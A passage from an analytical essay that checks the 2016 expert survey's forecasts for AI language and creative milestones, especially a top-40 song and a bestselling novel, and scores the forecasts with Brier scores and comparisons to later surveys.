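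On the strict reading, a system must write and perform the whole song, and the song must actually reach the top 40 of the Hot 100. This fits AI Impacts' description of the results, which imagined machines that could write pop hits as well as Taylor Swift can. The milestone has not been met on this reading. "Rubberz" had not risen above No. 58 when Stereogum reported on it in August, and even if it has climbed higher since, how much of the song humans made would still be in dispute. Under the one-year rule, the forecast would be on time if a system succeeded by autumn 2028.

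The artist milestone is not met on either reading. Even if we accept any artist and count keen fans as experienced listeners, it requires a song that a machine produced and a test in which those listeners failed to pick it out. Nobody has publicly shown both, but the forecast would be on time if somebody did so by spring 2028. Respondents gave the imitation an earlier date than the hit. They may have been right that imitation is technically easier, but a company that makes an original hit is much less likely to be sued than one that imitates an artist.

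## Can machines write bestselling fiction?

The surveyed experts gave AI even odds of writing a bestseller by 2049, by far the latest date among the 13 milestones. The task was to write a novel or short story "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues shortened this to "writing a bestselling book (by 2049)", which leaves out short stories and replaces a standard of quality with a sales result.

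Of the 27 people who answered, those asked about fixed years gave median chances of 1% within ten years (by mid-2026), 25% within 20 and 62.5% within 50, according to AI Impacts. This 1% was the lowest ten-year figure for any of the 32 milestones, below the 5% for proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Respondents given fixed probabilities were less doubtful, expecting a 10% chance after ten years, 50% after 30 and 90% after 50.

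### What the list measures

The *New York Times* surveys tens of thousands of bookstores every week and keeps their identities secret (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026, *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*), so nobody outside the paper can recompute its ranking. An editor there told Horowitz-Ghazi that the data cover most of the country's book sales and that staff analyse them so the list will reflect "organic demand". BookPal, a bookseller that reports its sales to the paper, says the *Times* also applies editorial judgment.

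The secrecy is partly a defence against cheating. In the 1960s the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported to the *Times*, then sent her readers there and bought copies herself. In 1995 it emerged that a business book's authors had hired a firm to buy it in bulk. The *Times* now prints a dagger beside titles with suspicious bulk sales, but it still lists them.

Honest marketing helps too. *Silver Elite*, a fantasy romance written under an unknown pen name, reached the list about six weeks after publication. Jezebel credits much of its success to its selection by a book club and its decorated page edges, which collectors like. Being on the list also increases a book's sales.

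An author's name can matter even more. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in three months. After a newspaper revealed that Rowling had written it, the same novel went to the top of the bestseller lists.

Many novels produced with AI are on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which requires authors to sell their e-books only through Amazon. The *Times* doesn't track e-books that only one shop sells, so those editions couldn't make the list however well they sold.

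It is also unclear how a short story would qualify. The list ranks books, so a magazine story can't appear on it, but a collection can, and in principle so could a single story sold as a slim book. Perhaps the organisers meant a story as good as those in bestselling collections. That would be far easier than writing a novel, because the machine would have to keep only a few thousand words coherent.

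### Readers who don't know the author

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative blind comparison. Three language models and graduates of leading American creative writing programmes each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers saw a human and a machine excerpt side by side and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

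In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors.

The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the machine's excerpt with probability *p*, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the machine with the odds of choosing the person:

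$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

When trained writers judged the quality of prompted text, the odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human. By this formula, they chose the machine about 27% of the time, so they preferred the human by less than three to one. The table shows how often each group chose the machine. The figures for prompted models are converted from the odds ratios.

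| Readers | Model | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference, partly, it seems, because it removed the clichés that had marked the prompted excerpts as machine writing. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

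The trained writers' 58% is less certain than the other figures, because with only 28 readers the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%. The human writers were also at a disadvantage, because they were imitating someone else, while the fine-tuned model had trained on every book that person had published. A novelist writing in their own voice would be harder to beat.

The general readers matter more for a bestseller, though, because people like them buy most of the books. In 2025 they already preferred the prompted models' writing by a modest margin, and those models dated from 2024. They also hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better, so a machine could find a large audience without pleasing all of them. The experiment used literary authors, but thrillers and romances, which fill much of the *Times* list, follow more familiar patterns and are probably easier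 to imitate.

### From an excerpt to a novel

A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long as the longest of these excerpts, and some faults only show at that length. A striking metaphor may please a reader once and annoy them the fifth time. A character can know a secret in chapter 12 that nobody tells her until chapter 20. The opportunities for contradiction grow faster than the book does, because any scene can conflict with any other. With *n* scenes, the number of pairs is

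$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A story with three scenes has three pairs to keep consistent, and a novel with 60 has 1,770.

The complaints about *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that readers suspected of being machine-written, are typical. Readers pointed to nonsensical metaphors and odd, repetitive phrasing, and the *New York Times* found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. People also write books with these flaws, so sameness between books is a more telling sign. Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, an Arabic translation of an article in *The Atlantic*, notes that a suspicious number of new Amazon books have main characters with identical names.

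Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wrote in 2025 that a language model could not, by itself, balance coherence, quality, theme and plot over thousands of words, though they thought this was a matter of time. People get around the problem by having a model draft an outline and character notes, then generate the book a scene or chapter at a time, and they correct the draft as they go.

A language model can now refer back to chapter one while writing chapter 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in a whole grammar book in early 2024, and a novel is of similar length. But besides keeping track of the facts, a novelist has to decide what to hold back, which threads to resolve and when a joke has worn out, and a model can make those choices badly even with the entire manuscript available.

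The models of late 2026 are several generations newer than those in the experiment and very likely better at this. But nobody appears to have run a blind test in which readers compare whole novels by people and by current models, so the best evidence about book-length work comes from sales.

### What sells on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the AI-text detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, chosen at random from genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. The novels were published between January 2023 and March 2026, and the researchers had daily sales figures for them until June 2026. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram attributed more than 25% of its text to a machine.

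One book in five met that definition. Together these books accounted for 12.1% of the sample's early sales, while the 62.9% of books with no detected AI text accounted for 71.7%. On average, a book with substantial AI text therefore sold a little over half as many copies as one with none. Books with substantial AI text were also less likely to be hits, making up only 10% of the top 5% by early sales.

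Their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about a fifth by spring 2026, when they also accounted for 31% of new entries to the genres' top 25s. Much of this growth must come from the large number of new titles rather than from better writing. Still, the 15 books that earned the most each took in over $220,000 before Amazon's commission, and the best seller among them sold 80,431 copies.

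The detector's percentage doesn't show who invented the plot, rewrote the dialogue or threw away the bad chapters. It may also be too high or too low. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced, and in the 2025 experiment detectors mostly missed text from fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and Liu's team found that, among top-selling books, those with substantial AI text shared more rare phrases with existing books than the others did. The overlap was greatest in the books that earned the most. Perhaps the models had learned what worked for earlier authors, but the correlation doesn't prove that the borrowed language sold the books.

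Coral Hart, a romance novelist who is unusually open about her methods, has used AI to write 370 novels under 21 pen names since 2025 and has earned "high six figures", according to a *Guardian* article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Kindle Unlimited pays authors by the page read, so people evidently read much of her work. But according to an earlier report, she had sold about 50,000 copies across more than 200 novels. She earns a good living by publishing many books, but average sales of about 250 copies each are far below those of a bestseller.

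### The dispute over *Daggermouth*

One of the books the detector flagged may have been a true bestseller. H. M. Wolfe first published *Daggermouth*, a romance between a president's son and the assassin hired to kill him, as a Kindle e-book. In February 2026 Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel, and it spent months on *USA Today*'s bestseller list, according to Annabaa. The hardcover came out in late July. It reached number one in hardcover fiction on *Publishers Weekly*'s list, which WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026) reproduces, and number ten on a list compiled from independent bookstores, according to Authorlink (2026). Rankings depend heavily on which shops report, but a number-one hardcover would almost certainly sell enough for the *Times* list.

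Pangram reportedly attributed 60% of the text to AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes *The Atlantic*'s Will Oremus as conceding that "there is no definitive proof that Wolfe used AI", and Wolfe denies using it. Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Oremus that such a score would be "almost statistically impossible" for a book written entirely by a human.

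The score is real evidence, because Pangram did very well in independent tests and a whole novel gives it plenty of text. But the passages of a novel aren't independent samples. If the detector mistakes something in the author's style for AI writing, it could do so on every page, and the book's length wouldn't average out the error. Several readers quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World objected to the detector and the lack of proof. One of them, the fantasy romance author S. M. Sloane, couldn't tell whether Wolfe had used AI but warned that people confuse books that feel familiar with books that feel artificial. It would be unfair to treat the novel as machine-written on this evidence.

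### Prizes and cancelled deals

The clearest example of machine-written fiction winning a prize is a short story. In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won a second-tier prize in a Chinese science fiction contest with a story that a chatbot had written in response to 66 prompts. He cut it from about 43,000 characters to 6,000. Rie Qudan's novel, which won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, is more famous, but she said that only about 5% of it came word for word from ChatGPT.

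Publishers have since become much more suspicious. Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that November. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Pangram's founder tested the book and got a result of 78% AI. Hachette cancelled the American edition in 2026. Ballard denied using AI herself and blamed someone she had hired, according to Fortune (2026).

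The most expensive book deal to collapse was that of Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry. Fourteen bidders competed for his first crime novel, and an imprint of Macmillan won with a reported $2.4 million for two books. On 29 July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) notes that nobody has established that a machine wrote any of it, and Falade says he has dated drafts and notes. He may have lost the deal over a suspicion he had no sure way to disprove, but if a model did write much of the book, editors at major publishers thought its work was worth a large sum.

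Similar cases followed that autumn. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Kathryn O'Connor Mertens reportedly lost her agent over *Wild Horse Country*, which she says she wrote herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. None of these reports gives a reliable figure for how much a machine wrote.

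Publishers have a commercial reason, as well as a moral one, to be cautious about machine-written novels. American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine generated without enough human authorship, so a rival could legally reprint it. Novels usually reach the *Times* list through a big publisher's marketing and distribution, which an openly machine-written novel would struggle to get, however good it was. The absence of such novels from the list is therefore weak evidence about what language models can write.

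### The verdict on the bestseller

On the loose reading, language models met the milestone by July 2026, about 23 years before the forecast's 50% date. Under this reading, the list is a measure of commercial appeal, and a person may plan, steer and edit the book. In a sample that covered a small part of the market, the detector found substantial AI text in fifteen novels that each earned over $220,000. Books that sell on that scale without a large publisher's marketing seem good enough for the list. This conclusion doesn't depend on *Daggermouth* or any other disputed title, because it's very unlikely that the detector was wrong about all fifteen.

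This verdict is less certain than the one on the hit song. A book could enter the "substantial" group with a quarter of its text from a machine, so some of these novels may be mostly human-written. Nobody knows which models their authors used, so the verdict is dated by the study rather than by a particular system's release. A judge who wants one identified novel that a machine mostly wrote should mark the milestone unmet.

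On the strict reading, a system has to write a whole novel or story by itself, and the work has to appear on the *Times* list. Nobody has publicly shown a system doing this, so the milestone is not met.

Whether the 1% forecast was a good one depends on which verdict is right. If the loose verdict is right, the one-year rule makes the task feasible by July 2025, nine years after the survey, and the typical respondent in the fixed-years group had almost ruled out something that happened. The other group's 10% was also low, but it was a much better forecast. If the strict verdict is right, 1% will have been a good forecast unless a system succeeds publicly by mid-2027.

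The 2049 date is harder to fault on its own. The forecast gave a 50% chance of success by then, so an early success doesn't prove it wrong, and on the strict reading it has more than two decades left to run. But within ten years of the survey, machines were writing passages that trained writers preferred to their colleagues' work, and researchers in later surveys gave much earlier dates. The remaining difficulties are writing at book length and finding publishers willing to print the result. Only the length problem depends on what AI can do, and solving it seems unlikely to take until 2049.

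## How accurate were the forecasts taken together?

One milestone isn't enough to judge whether a forecast was good. If something happens after a researcher gave it a 10% chance, the researcher may have misjudged it or just been unlucky. But across many good forecasts, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen, and about half of those given a 50% chance. Levermore ran this kind of test on all 32 milestones in February 2023. A second test is possible using the respondents' ten-year answers, since the ten years ended in mid-2026.

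The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If *f* is the probability given to an event, *x* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and there are *N* events, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-x_i)^2$$

A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

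### Levermore's score for all 32 milestones

Levermore used the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group, because the earliest date in the other group's question was still more than three years away. He needed the probability that the group gave each milestone at 5.5 years, but he knew only when each forecast reached 10%, 50% and 90%. He therefore rounded down to the highest of these that the forecast had reached by then. For example, the translation forecast reached 10% at three years and 50% at seven, so he scored it as 10%. If a forecast took more than 5.5 years to reach even 10%, as the one for the bestseller did, he rounded up to 10%.

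The table groups the 32 milestones by the probability this rule gives them. The last column adds up the squared gaps.

| Probability used | Milestones | Judged met by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives Levermore's Brier score of 0.21. He also estimated by eye, without rounding down, that respondents had expected about nine milestones to be feasible by then, close to the ten he counted as met. He concluded that the respondents had done a fairly good job.

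Levermore thought that rounding down penalised the respondents unfairly. An alternative is to interpolate, drawing a straight line between each pair of stated points and reading off the value at 5.5 years. This gives 9.2 expected milestones, which supports the estimate he made by eye, but the Brier score is 0.22, no better than before. The higher probabilities improve the score on milestones that were met but worsen it on the others. The probability for Angry Birds, which was not met, rises from 50% to 80%, increasing its squared gap from 0.25 to 0.64.

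The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gave a score of 0.19. Readers' arguments then led to changes in two verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21. The whole increase came from marking game explanations as met, because they had a forecast of only 10%. Marking StarCraft as unmet made no difference, because a 50% forecast gets the same score either way.

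### Is 0.21 a good score?

The respondents' score of 0.21 is better than they would have got by saying 50% for every milestone, and better than the 0.31 they would have got by expecting no progress and saying 0% every time. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones, could have said 31% for each and would also have scored 0.21. The respondents didn't know the total in advance, so matching that score is respectable, but it suggests that they weren't much good at telling which milestones would come first.

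Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a way to separate these two abilities. The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration}+\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}$$

Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities were from the frequency of success. It is 0.018, mostly because the 10% forecasts came true 25% of the time. Uncertainty, which depends only on the share of milestones that were met, is 0.215. Resolution, the credit for giving higher probabilities to the milestones that were more likely to be met, is only 0.021. About 70% of it comes from poker, the only milestone with a 90% forecast.

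Levermore tested the ordering differently, by shuffling the forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones, and he took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and that shuffle scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. The evidence that researchers could rank the milestones is therefore weaker than his comparison suggests.

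He also calculated how the researchers would have scored with earlier or later dates. He reports a penalty of 0.29 if all their dates are divided by 1.5. If they are multiplied by 1.5, his post gives 0.26 in the summary and 0.27 in the body. Applying the rule he describes to his own table gives smaller penalties, 0.25 for the earlier dates and 0.24 for the later ones. The researchers' actual dates still do best, but by about half the margin he reported. He may have used a slightly different rule in his spreadsheet.

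Scores for other sets of questions are a poor guide to how good 0.21 is, because a Brier score depends heavily on how uncertain the events were. A good forecaster with hard questions can score worse than a mediocre one with easy questions. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave his own predictions about AI a score of 0.22 and called this slightly better than chance, but his questions may have been harder or easier than the survey's.

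### Ahead in language, behind in games and robotics

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. He judged that four milestones with a 50% forecast were still unmet: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Six milestones with only a 10% forecast had been met, including writing Python code, two of the three kinds of question answering, and explaining a machine's moves in a game.

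Some of the contrast may reflect what labs chose to work on, since they neglected several of the games and Levermore counted only public results.

Mathematics is now one of the areas where AI has progressed faster than forecast. The fixed-years group gave a 5% chance that by mid-2026 AI would routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals. As late as January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Later in the year it said this forecast had clearly failed, then found on a closer look that the result was more ambiguous. One paper would fall far short of the survey's milestone, but even someone following the field closely had underestimated the next few months of progress.

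### The 13 language and creative milestones

Levermore's rule gives 12 of the 13 language and creative milestones a probability of 10%. The exception is the factoid milestone, at 50%. He counted factoids as met, along with transcription, open-ended questions and questions without definite answers. The Brier score on his verdicts is

$$\frac{3\times0.81+1\times0.25+9\times0.01}{13}=\frac{2.77}{13}=0.21$$

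This is the same as Alexander's score for all 32 milestones. But with only 13 milestones, changing the verdict on one 10% forecast moves the average by 0.8/13, or 0.06. Counting the essay as met, as several of his readers would have, raises the score to 0.27. Counting translation as well, as Alexander first did, raises it to 0.34, considerably worse than always forecasting 50%.

On the strict readings, no system had met any of the 13 milestones by February 2023, and the score falls to 0.03. The table shows how the choice of verdicts changes the score under both methods.

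| Verdicts as of February 2023 | Number met | Score, rounding down | Score, interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict readings | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Levermore's | 4 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Levermore's, plus the essay | 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Levermore's, plus the essay and translation | 6 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The more leniently the machines are judged, the less accurate the researchers' forecasts look, because the researchers expected the machines to achieve little by then. Even the very low score under strict judging shows little skill, because a forecast of 0% for everything would have scored a perfect zero.

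Interpolation makes the disputed verdicts matter less because it puts the essay at 38% and translation at 35%. Respondents expected both to reach a 50% chance in about seven years, so rounding down to 10% makes them look much less likely than the median respondent thought. The interpolated scores are therefore fairer. On Levermore's verdicts or more generous ones, they stay close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

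His verdict on factoids was probably premature, but changing it would leave the rounded score the same and add less than 0.01 to the interpolated score, because the forecast was so close to 50%.

### The ten-year answers

AI Impacts published the median probability that the fixed-years group gave for mid-2026. For the fixed-probabilities group, ten years is often one of the stated points, so the probability can be read directly. Translation and the essay have no ten-year point, and interpolation gives 65% for each.

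The table compares the two groups' forecasts with the strict and loose verdicts as of December 2026. The totals under the forecasts are sums of the medians and show roughly how many milestones a typical respondent would have expected.

| Milestone | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 50% | 90% | Not met | Met |
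| Transcription | 65% | 50% | Met | Met |
| Translation | 50% | 65% | Met | Met |
| Telephone banking | 40% | 90% | Not met | Not met |
| Reading aloud | 50% | 50% | Not met | Met |
| History essay | 25% | 65% | Met | Met |
| Open-ended questions | 50% | 50% | Not met | Met |
| Translation from subtitles | 30% | 50% | Not met | Not met |
| Questions without definite answers | 40% | 50% | Not met | Met |
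| Song in an artist's style | 60% | 50% | Not met | Not met |
| Top-40 song | 27.5% | 50% | Not met | Met |
| Translation from one bilingual document | 20% | 10% | Not met | Not met |
| Bestseller | 1% | 10% | Not met | Met |
| Total expected or met | 5.1 | 6.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Brier score, strict reading | 0.20 | 0.28 | | |
| Brier score, loose reading | 0.32 | 0.28 | | |

The fixed-years group expected about five of the 13 milestones to be feasible by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities group gave 11 of them at least a 50% chance, but its probabilities add up to only about seven milestones, because seven of those 11 were at exactly 50%. Three milestones were met on the strict readings and nine on the loose ones, so both totals were too optimistic by the strict count and too pessimistic by the loose one.

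The fixed-years group did better on the strict readings and the fixed-probabilities group on the loose ones, so the results don't show which framing produces better forecasts. Averaging the two groups' probabilities for each milestone gives 0.22 on the strict readings and 0.29 on the loose ones.

The fixed-probabilities group's two scores are identical by coincidence. Six verdicts change from strict to loose, but four of them concern 50% forecasts and don't affect the score. The other two cancel out, because the group gains 0.8 on factoids, which it thought very likely, and loses 0.8 on the bestseller, which it thought very unlikely.

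On the loose readings, the bestseller accounts for almost a quarter of the fixed-years group's total penalty. If a judge marks that milestone as unmet and keeps the other loose verdicts, the group's score falls from 0.32 to 0.25. If the judge also marks the Top-40 song as unmet, the score falls to 0.21. Both verdicts are close calls, and they are the two least certain "met" verdicts in the table.

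Tetlock and colleagues also use a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident forecasts especially heavily when they fail. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event occurs, while a 1% forecast gets a penalty of 4.6 if the event occurs. Under this rule, the bestseller forecast would make up about a third of the fixed-years group's total penalty on the loose readings.

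These results are also provisional, because the one-year rule leaves the unmet milestones open until mid-2027. Telephone banking could make the biggest difference, because the fixed-probabilities group gave it a 90% chance. If a company demonstrated an AI system that handled telephone banking as well as human operators by then, the group's score would fall from 0.28 to 0.22.

The results are similar for the aggregate forecast, which combines both groups. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being met within ten years. Of the nine that are language or creative tasks, three have been met on the strict readings and seven on the loose ones.

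### One advance, several milestones

The thirteen results are a small sample, and they aren't independent. On the loose readings, OpenAI's GPT models met the translation and essay milestones and all three question-answering milestones between December 2021 and March 2025. GPT-4 met the translation and essay milestones on the same day. Language models probably also wrote much of the text in the bestselling novels. Respondents who underestimated language models were therefore likely to be wrong about several milestones at once.

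The same dependence affects Levermore's score for all 32 milestones. He counted ten as met, five of them because of language models: the three kinds of question, Python code and explaining a game's moves. If language models had arrived a couple of years later and all five had still been unmet, the researchers would have received a much better score for the same forecasts, 0.11 instead of 0.21.

Benchmark results suggest that language abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subject categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model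 predicts that model's scores on 39 benchmarks quite accurately.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) similarly found that one underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores among 77 openly available models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The paper compares this with 40–60% for the general factor in human intelligence tests.

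These figures don't measure how closely the survey's milestones are linked. They mostly compare models on written tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, not on how they sing or speak on the phone. Large recent models also beat small old ones at nearly everything, which by itself produces high correlations. And two abilities can improve together while one remains much further from its milestone. For example, models have met the milestone for ordinary translation but not the one for translation from a single bilingual document.

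A weaker link would still matter a great deal. If every pair among *n* milestones has a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 13 milestones and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the result is 2.8, so the 13 outcomes would provide about as much evidence as three unrelated ones.

If the fixed-years group's probabilities were exactly right and the milestones were independent, the number met within ten years would typically fall within about 1.6 of the expected 5.1, so nine would be a large surprise. With a correlation of 0.3 between milestones, the typical spread would roughly double, to about 3.5, and both three and nine would be fairly ordinary. Even the loose verdicts are therefore only modest evidence that the group was too pessimistic in general, though they are still strong evidence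 against its 1% forecast for the bestseller.

### Medians and individual researchers

All these scores are for the median answer, which is usually more accurate than a typical person's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) predicted events in AI, climate, weapons and other fields. On the 38 questions with known answers, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecast. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

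Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones would show how reliable individual experts were. This is difficult to judge because each respondent saw only four milestones. A researcher who got all four right might have been perceptive or might have been given easy ones.

### Ten years and fifty years

People often cite the 2016 survey for its more distant forecasts. Levermore thought his results should make people slightly more confident in the unresolved forecasts, but he warned that short-range accuracy might not carry over. There is little data on whether accuracy over ten years predicts accuracy over 50. Rethink Priorities found few public records of scored forecasts for more than about a year ahead. Older long-range predictions are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses.

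Tetlock and colleagues had rare data from 1988 and 1997, when specialists and generalists estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 the forecasters also predicted changes to national borders. Forecasts that looked further ahead were less accurate on both subjects, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better), but not on borders, where the averages were 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for generalists.

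The low scores don't mean that these people were better forecasters than the AI researchers, because few of the events happened and someone who always said 0% would also have scored well. The study was also small, with four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Still, it suggests that long-range accuracy depends on the subject, and that expertise doesn't always help. Nobody knows whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or borders in this respect.

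In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not hold noticeably different views about the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 than less accurate participants did. Short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason so far to prefer one view of that risk to another. The more accurate participants may still prove better at the long-range questions, which have not been resolved.

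The 2016 survey's long-range forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Grace and colleagues' aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. For the full automation of all jobs, which is nearly the same thing, the 50% date is 2138. Accurate forecasts for translation and transcription can't show which date is more credible.

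## Did researchers surveyed later forecast these milestones better?

Researchers answered similar questions in 2019, after seeing early transformer models; in 2022, after GPT-3; and in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. These later groups expected AI to write a bestseller much sooner than the 2016 group had, which now looks like an improvement. On most of the other language milestones they did no better than the 2016 group, and sometimes worse, so Alexander suspected that the 2016 respondents had been lucky.

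### "Achieved and made public"

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey used forecasts from 296 authors at the same two conferences. It reused 18 of the 2016 milestones, including seven language or creative tasks. Respondents were asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible, because outsiders can check a public achievement much more easily.

The new wording should push dates later, because labs may neglect a feasible task for years. Researchers must therefore have become more optimistic about any milestone whose date moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. A move to a later date may only reflect the delay between feasibility and a public result.

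Zhang and colleagues also made several tasks harder. The high-school history essay became a ten-page essay for a college class. In the 2016 wording, the song only had to be good enough to reach the Top 40, and the novel or short story good enough to reach the best-seller list. In the 2019 version, the song and novel had to actually reach them, and a short story no longer counted. Forecasting the 2019 bestseller task therefore meant predicting how publishers and readers would behave as well as how AI would progress.

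### Why the 2016 bestseller has two dates

Zhang and colleagues report that the 50% date for the bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in theirs. The original paper gives 2049 for the 2016 survey because it averaged the respondents' curves, while Zhang and colleagues used a single median curve. When they applied the original method to the 2016 answers, they also got 2049, so the method accounts for the whole difference between 2049 and 2059.

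The table shows the 50% dates under both rules. A date of 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| Milestone | 2016, original rule | 2019, original rule | 2016, median curve | 2019, median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 2024.3 | 2025.0 | 2026.6 | 2024.9 |
| Translation | 2024.4 | 2025.8 | 2024.4 | 2025.5 |
| Telephone banking | 2024.7 | 2026.2 | 2022.4 | 2025.9 |
| Reading aloud | 2025.4 | 2023.2 | 2025.8 | 2024.8 |
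| History essay (college essay in 2019) | 2026.0 | 2026.3 | 2025.3 | 2026.9 |
| Top-40 song | 2027.9 | 2028.0 | 2038.9 | 2031.2 |
| Bestseller | 2049.5 | 2034.8 | 2058.8 | 2034.1 |

The choice of rule also affects milestones other than the bestseller. Zhang and colleagues name the hit song as a task on which researchers had grown more optimistic. Their median curve brings its date forward by almost eight years, but under the original rule the date doesn't change. They also found that 13 of the 18 reused milestones had earlier dates in 2019, but their figures under the original rule show only seven. The general rise in optimism is therefore much less certain than the headline result suggests, although the harder wording may obscure some of it.

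The forecast for the bestseller changed a lot under either rule. The fixed-years group's median chance of it happening within ten years rose from 1% in 2016 to 20% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with transformers may explain the change. The fixed-probabilities group's answers for how long it would take to reach a 50% chance still ranged from three years to 1,000. With only 35 answers in 2019, even a shift this large just missed statistical significance on one of Zhang and colleagues' tests (*p* = 0.055).

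Two of the 2019 forecasts were close. Under the original rule, researchers expected public success at transcription by the start of 2025 and at translation by late 2025. On the strict readings, systems met those milestones in October 2024 and April 2025. For reading aloud, the 2019 forecast was less accurate than the 2016 one. Researchers moved the date from mid-2025 to early 2023, about two years before cloned voices met even the loose reading.

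### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

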